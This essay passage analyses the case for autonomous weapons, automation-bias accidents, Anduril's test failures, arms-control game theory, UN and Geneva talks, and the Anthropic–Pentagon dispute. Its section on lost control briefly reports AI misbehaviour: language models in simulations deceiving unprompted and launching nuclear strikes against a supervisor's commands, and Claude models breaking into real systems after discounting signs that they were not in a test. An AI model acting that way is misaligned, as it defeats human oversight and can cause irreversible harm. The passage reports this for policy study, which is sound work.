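Automation bias could keep an officer from noticing bad advice. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to a crew under attack. It does suggest that training could help, depending on what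 is taught.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified both aircraft as missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a war with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error could bring down a friendly plane.

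The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 was a different kind of mistake, in which people misread correct data from a machine. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. This supports Brose's low opinion of human decisions under stress, though it gives no reason to think the ship would not have fired in automatic mode.

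Sometimes a person does better by ignoring the machine. Scharre's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, but he later said the odds that the alarm was real had seemed about even, so the case also shows the danger of relying on such luck.

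Bode and Watts include both the Patriot and the *Vincennes* cases in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defense systems. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." Their conditions for real control are close to Roff and Moyes's, but they add that an operator must know where the system tends to fail and be able to question what it proposes. They want these conditions written into law.

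All of these accidents involved defensive weapons, for which Brose would accept a lower bar. His reasoning holds during a heavy missile attack, when hesitation gets people killed. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so firing quickly was less useful and more dangerous. The bar should depend on who else is in the sky, not just on whether the weapon is defensive. A defensive system could also start the kind of clash Scharre fears by shooting down a rival's patrol plane.

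### Anduril's failures in testing

In November 2025, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* reported failures of Anduril's systems, which The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Altius attack drones crashed twice during Air Force tests in November. Ukrainian personnel complained that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Semafor quotes Reuters as concluding that the company's drones had made a "limited impact" in Ukraine.

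None of these reports describes a weapon attacking the wrong target. The boats stopped when something went wrong, which is fairly safe behavior. In a war, though, a dozen motionless boats would be easy targets, so commanders would want to loosen whatever rule had stopped them.

Anduril replied, not Brose himself, but the reply fits his view that trust in machines comes from training and testing. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in a blog post. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* states that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that an Altius flew successfully two days after a software fault halted its demonstration. According to DroneXL (2025), a spokeswoman called the reported failures "isolated examples" and said that the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments, but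 she gave no success rate.

Anduril is right that engineers find faults by provoking them, and a weapons company that reported no failures would deserve more suspicion. But 2,000 hours is not much when the fault is rare and the fleet is large. If a dangerous fault had never appeared in that time, it could still occur as often as once in about 670 hours, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a thousand drones flying for ten hours each would have about 15 such faults in one day, even if the enemy did nothing to make them more likely.

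### Two kinds of lost control

AI risk writers use "loss of control" for two different dangers. The first is a weapon, or a whole automated force, that acts outside its commander's intent. The Patriot shootdowns were a small example, and a flash war would be a large one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, also argue that leaders will find it easier to start wars when machines replace soldiers who might die, so small conflicts could become more common and some would grow. This argument does not depend on machines malfunctioning or being very intelligent.

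The other danger is that advanced AI comes to pursue aims that people can no longer correct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) discusses both dangers and links them through competition, which pushes militaries to hand decisions to systems they do not fully trust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which language models deceived without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. It argues that a country's own models might attack when its government does not want war, and that nobody can currently verify that they won't.

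This second argument is hard to apply to most of what Brose wants to build, because a program that tells a destroyer from a freighter has no obvious way to form plans of its own. The argument becomes more serious if general-purpose models start to direct many weapons at once or to plan operations. The military evidence for it so far comes mostly from simulations, but there is some evidence from real systems outside the military. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests after discounting signs that their surroundings were real. Good conduct in the real world therefore cannot depend on a model recognizing that it is no longer in a test.

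### Deterrence and the problem of two tested systems

Brose could reply that deterring a war also prevents its escalation. He told a House committee in December 2024 that America's defense industry had helped to deter war for decades but had not kept pace with the times (Brose 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). If autonomous weapons restored that deterrent, they might be worth some added risk of accidents. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, but suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapons cut the yearly chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from 3 percent to 1 percent and added a 0.5 percent chance of accidental war. The total yearly chance of war would fall by half, to about 1.5 percent. If they cut the chance of invasion only to 2.8 percent, the total would rise to about 3.3 percent.

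RAND's wargame gives this reply mixed support. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a government that puts its own people at risk looks more committed. But it suggested that allies and enemies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment. On this evidence, the mix of carriers, crewed fighters and robots that Brose now favors is a better deterrent than the mostly robotic force of his 2019 essay.

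Brose's answer to unreliable machines is testing, which is a good answer but does much less to stop two reliable machines from reacting badly to each other. For example, American drones might switch on a targeting radar whenever an unknown aircraft comes within 20 kilometers, while Chinese drones might treat a targeting radar as an attack and fire. Both rules are sensible, and both could pass every test that their own side runs. But shooting would start the first time the drones met, even though none of them had malfunctioned.

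The Pentagon can test against a guess at China's software, but China will hide the real version. Brose offers no answer to this problem in his essay or interviews. Rules that made machines wait for a person before returning fire would reduce the danger, but they would also reduce the speed he is counting on to win.

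## Treaty talks, China and the prospects for agreed limits

American weapons that needed human approval to return fire could lose the opening exchange of a war to Chinese weapons that did not. In his 2019 essay, republished by Majalla, Brose argued more broadly that China and Russia were "proceeding with fewer ethical concerns" and that Washington should not "unilaterally cede that advantage to its rivals."

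Brose made a milder version of this argument in 2026. He told Douthat that some people conclude from the security dilemma that America must take humans out of the loop because its adversaries will. "There's a degree to which that's real," he said. He also rejected an outright ban as unsophisticated.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive arming makes others less safe, so that they arm too. Brose describes only one side of this dilemma, the danger that China builds autonomous weapons and America does not. But Chinese planners could easily mistake a thousand robotic fighters near their coast, meant to protect Taiwan, for a force meant to destroy their bases, and they could respond by automating more of their own forces.

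### Restraint by one side and limits on both

Brose's 2019 argument depends on the word "unilaterally." The argument is a good reason not to give up autonomous weapons alone, but it does not count against a limit that China also accepts. The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers, listing the value to the United States first and the value to China second.

| | China limits | China races |
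|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other does, the United States and China each score one point more by racing than by limiting. So both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both limited. Brose is right that limiting alone is the worst outcome for the United States, but his critics are right that it is worse for both countries to race than for both to limit.

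Verification could deter cheating even if inspectors missed some violations. Suppose the other side has a probability *p* of discovering cheating early enough to race as well, which leaves the cheater with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying whenever *p* is above one half.

Repeated dealings help in a similar way. Suppose each country values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, and the agreement ends permanently once someone discovers cheating. With the numbers in the table, a country gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for at least seven years.

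Brose could object that a war over Taiwan might be decided in weeks, and the loser may have no later rounds in which to punish the other country for cheating. This objection is serious for limits on weapons that could decide the first days of a war, but much weaker for limits on other weapons. The table may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat. If racing alone made an accidental war likely enough to cut the payoff from 4 to below 3, each country would prefer to limit its weapons as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

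### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No country can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. Each draft goes to the Assembly's disarmament committee before the full Assembly. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
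| 2023 | 164–5–8 (November 1) | 152–4–11 (December 22) | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (November 5) | 166–3–15 (December 2) | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (November 6) | 164–6–7 (December 1) | Against | Against | Abstained |

The American reversal in 2025 put the country in a group of six with Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

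These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution only asked states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations." Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this extremely disappointing and reports that 42 states had said in September that they were ready to negotiate.

The 2024 abstentions give Brose some support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and all three Baltic states among the abstainers. Those countries have the most to fear from Russia, and they were less willing than most of Europe to endorse even a mild text.

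### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for negotiating limits is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step toward possible treaty talks, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

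Countries then met in Geneva from November 16 for a review conference that was supposed to decide what came next. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

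Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate." On Friday night, the treaty's supporters stopped insisting on a protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

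The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," but these were gone by 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected to them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement," while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay.

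Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but in this account of the final night the objections come from Russia. The American role is clearer from what Washington wanted beforehand. It largely preferred to let each state set its own controls under the law of war, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Russia's behavior fits Brose's picture of a rival that will accept no limits. But the United States didn't want binding limits either, so the talks never tested whether states could agree on them.

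Løvold says states that are serious about limits will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They have done this before, with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty would not answer Brose's argument, because it would bind only countries that were already willing, and even they might later leave. When the General Assembly voted on landmines in December 2025, several members of the landmine treaty were reportedly planning to leave it, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland had moved to withdraw because of the threat from Russia.

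### What China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The definition it gave the CCW that year, and repeated in 2022 for what it called unacceptable weapons, lists five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
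- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China apparently means that a weapon must have all five to be banned. A drone that hunts soldiers by itself is plainly an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, but it would escape the ban if its operator could call it back or if it could tell soldiers from civilians. Hardly any military would want a machine that it could not stop and that killed at random, so China is offering to give up something it has little reason to build.

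China's diplomacy therefore does not settle whether Brose is right about its scruples. China gives up nothing by abstaining, and it can keep its position vague as long as Russia and the United States block agreement. Its response to an American offer of a specific mutual limit would reveal more about its intentions than another decade of votes.

The one example of a specific limit came on November 16, 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had wanted to give up that control. The statement included no way to check compliance and did not cover the software that detects an attack or advises a president. Still, the two countries publicly agreed on a decision that machines should not make, which is more than the CCW has achieved.

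A year later, the General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including the parts that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The resolution went further than the Lima statement, so the American vote did not break that commitment, but it suggests that Washington has little interest in building on it.

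### Blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Both the United States and China had been working on lasers that could damage eyes, and both later joined the protocol. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no country has openly fielded a weapon it prohibits.

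Skeptics reply that blinding lasers were easy to give up. Armies could already stop enemy soldiers with rifles and artillery, and the protocol banning blinding lasers still let them use other lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. Brose thinks autonomous systems could decide a war with China. If he is right about their value, the laser ban is a weak precedent for a general ban on autonomous weapons.

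The protocol's wording is more useful. It bans a purpose, deliberate blinding, and leaves the technology alone. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work similarly, and it would limit Brose's plan for Taiwan less than he implies, because stopping an invasion mainly requires machines that destroy ships, aircraft and missiles. Attack drones that pick out individual soldiers would still matter if troops got ashore, as they do in Ukraine, so the ban would weaken the plan, but far less than giving up autonomy in air defense or against ships would.

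### Software is hard to inspect

Frank Kendall ran the Air Force when it chose Anduril to build a robotic fighter. In a 2026 book excerpt, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, he doubts that anyone could write and enforce a treaty. He sees no clear place to draw the line, because militaries want to automate target detection and attack planning by degrees. Separating defensive from offensive weapons does not help, since an air defense system can shoot down an airliner.

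Kendall finds one sharp boundary, between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger. But in a modern weapon the trigger is usually a digital switch. A government could legally automate everything else and hide code that closes the switch without a person. To find that code, inspectors would need detailed designs and extremely intrusive access, which Kendall says governments would refuse.

This is a strong argument against verifying what a weapon can do, but a weaker one against checking how a country has used it. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that each weapon keep a record of every attack, including the sensor data and the command from the person who authorized it. The government would promptly send a treaty organization a digital fingerprint of that record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. If another country later alleged a violation, inspectors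 could ask for the record and compare it with the fingerprint to see whether the government had changed it.

A government could still fake the record at the time of the attack, and few governments would open such files in the middle of a war. The method would also not detect a hidden autonomous mode that nobody had used. It might deter routine violations, but it could not guarantee that China would keep its promise on the first night of an invasion.

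But Kendall's point about the switch also complicates the race argument. If China could make its supervised drones autonomous with a software change, the United States could do the same with its own. A country that respected a limit on use might fall behind for days rather than years if it had kept testing the autonomous mode on its own ranges. An agreement that also banned testing would leave that country more exposed.

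In his 2021 article, Sauer accepts much of the skeptics' diagnosis. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, so negotiators cannot count autonomous weapons as they once counted nuclear missiles. He proposes rules about what humans must do, which would vary with the target and setting. A ship's crew could let its defenses fire at incoming missiles automatically, while an attack in a city would require much closer human judgment. He also argues that great powers have their own reasons for restraint, since any advantage will be brief once the technology spreads.

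The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, also favors working in stages. Its report *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), by Michael Klare, recommends starting with unofficial talks between experts, then moving through official talks and confidence-building measures toward formal limits. This approach is slow and depends on governments being willing to talk, but China and the United States would not have to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon before making progress.

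Some partial limits can be verified without inspecting software, because each side can watch what the other's machines do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for CNAS. It could set how close machines may approach each other and when they must keep their targeting radars off, which would reduce the danger that two well-tested systems start a fight. Ships and satellites could detect most violations. Brose's race argument is weak against such an agreement, because keeping drones apart in peacetime would not slow them down in a war.

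### Holding people accountable

Kendall would rather punish the people responsible for unlawful killings than ban the weapons they used. He would give designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders a legal duty to make sure a system follows the law of war. A specific official would certify each system, roughly as regulators certify that an aircraft is safe to fly. He also suggests stricter limits on civilian harm for machines than for people, and strict liability in some cases.

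Kendall's plan is more demanding than anything Brose proposes, and it would help with defective software. It would do much less about escalation, because a clash between two automated fleets could lead to war even if every commander followed the law, leaving nobody to convict. Accountability also depends on each country prosecuting its own people, so the plan is unlikely to restrain China if, as some Americans fear, China has fewer scruples.

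Kendall also asks why anyone should prefer to have humans kill one another when machines could fight instead. That would be a good question if machines fought only machines, but the drones in Ukraine chase soldiers, and any war over Taiwan would take place around millions of people.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits by refusing to sell for certain purposes. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them.

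The next day, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

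OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The published terms barred the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each strike, so the terms add very little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

Brose told Douthat that there was "plenty of blame to go around," but his view that suppliers should not veto how their products are used puts him on the Pentagon's side. He said Anduril cannot sell weapons on the condition that the government withhold them from Israel or not fire them in Yemen. He called a company's choice not to sell at all an "absolutely ethically supportable decision."

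It is reasonable to deny suppliers a veto over foreign policy, since voters did not elect the executives of Anduril or Anthropic. But Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, and a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails. Brose also praises companies' freedom to walk away without saying what should happen to one that does. That freedom is much weaker if the government can punish a company for refusing.

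A supplier's refusal is a weak limit because the Pentagon can find another supplier, as it did within a day, and because no American company's terms of service restrain China.

### The limits that would remain

If governments reject a treaty and companies have no say over how the military uses their products, the remaining limits are the law of war, Pentagon policy, Congress and the caution of officers who do not want weapons that malfunction. Brose trusts these limits. He told Douthat that the United States has built up laws and doctrine for new weapons over a very long time, and that they can handle whatever is new about autonomous weapons.

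Douthat then asked what happens in a long war, when countries have tended to drop their scruples, as they did with poison gas and the bombing of cities. Brose said it would be irresponsible not to fear this. He said few people before the Second World War could have imagined supporting the atomic bomb as ethical, and that what a country is willing to condone depends on its circumstances. Elected officials would have to make those decisions, he said, "and we pray they get them right."

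His answer is candid, but it means the limits he relies on could fail when the country most needs them. Most are also limits the United States places on itself. An American policy that requires human judgment does not bind China, so by Brose's own reasoning it gives China an advantage. Only a limit that China also accepts avoids that objection. Brose argues against a total ban and against unilateral American restraint, but he does not consider a narrower agreement with China in either the essay or the interview.
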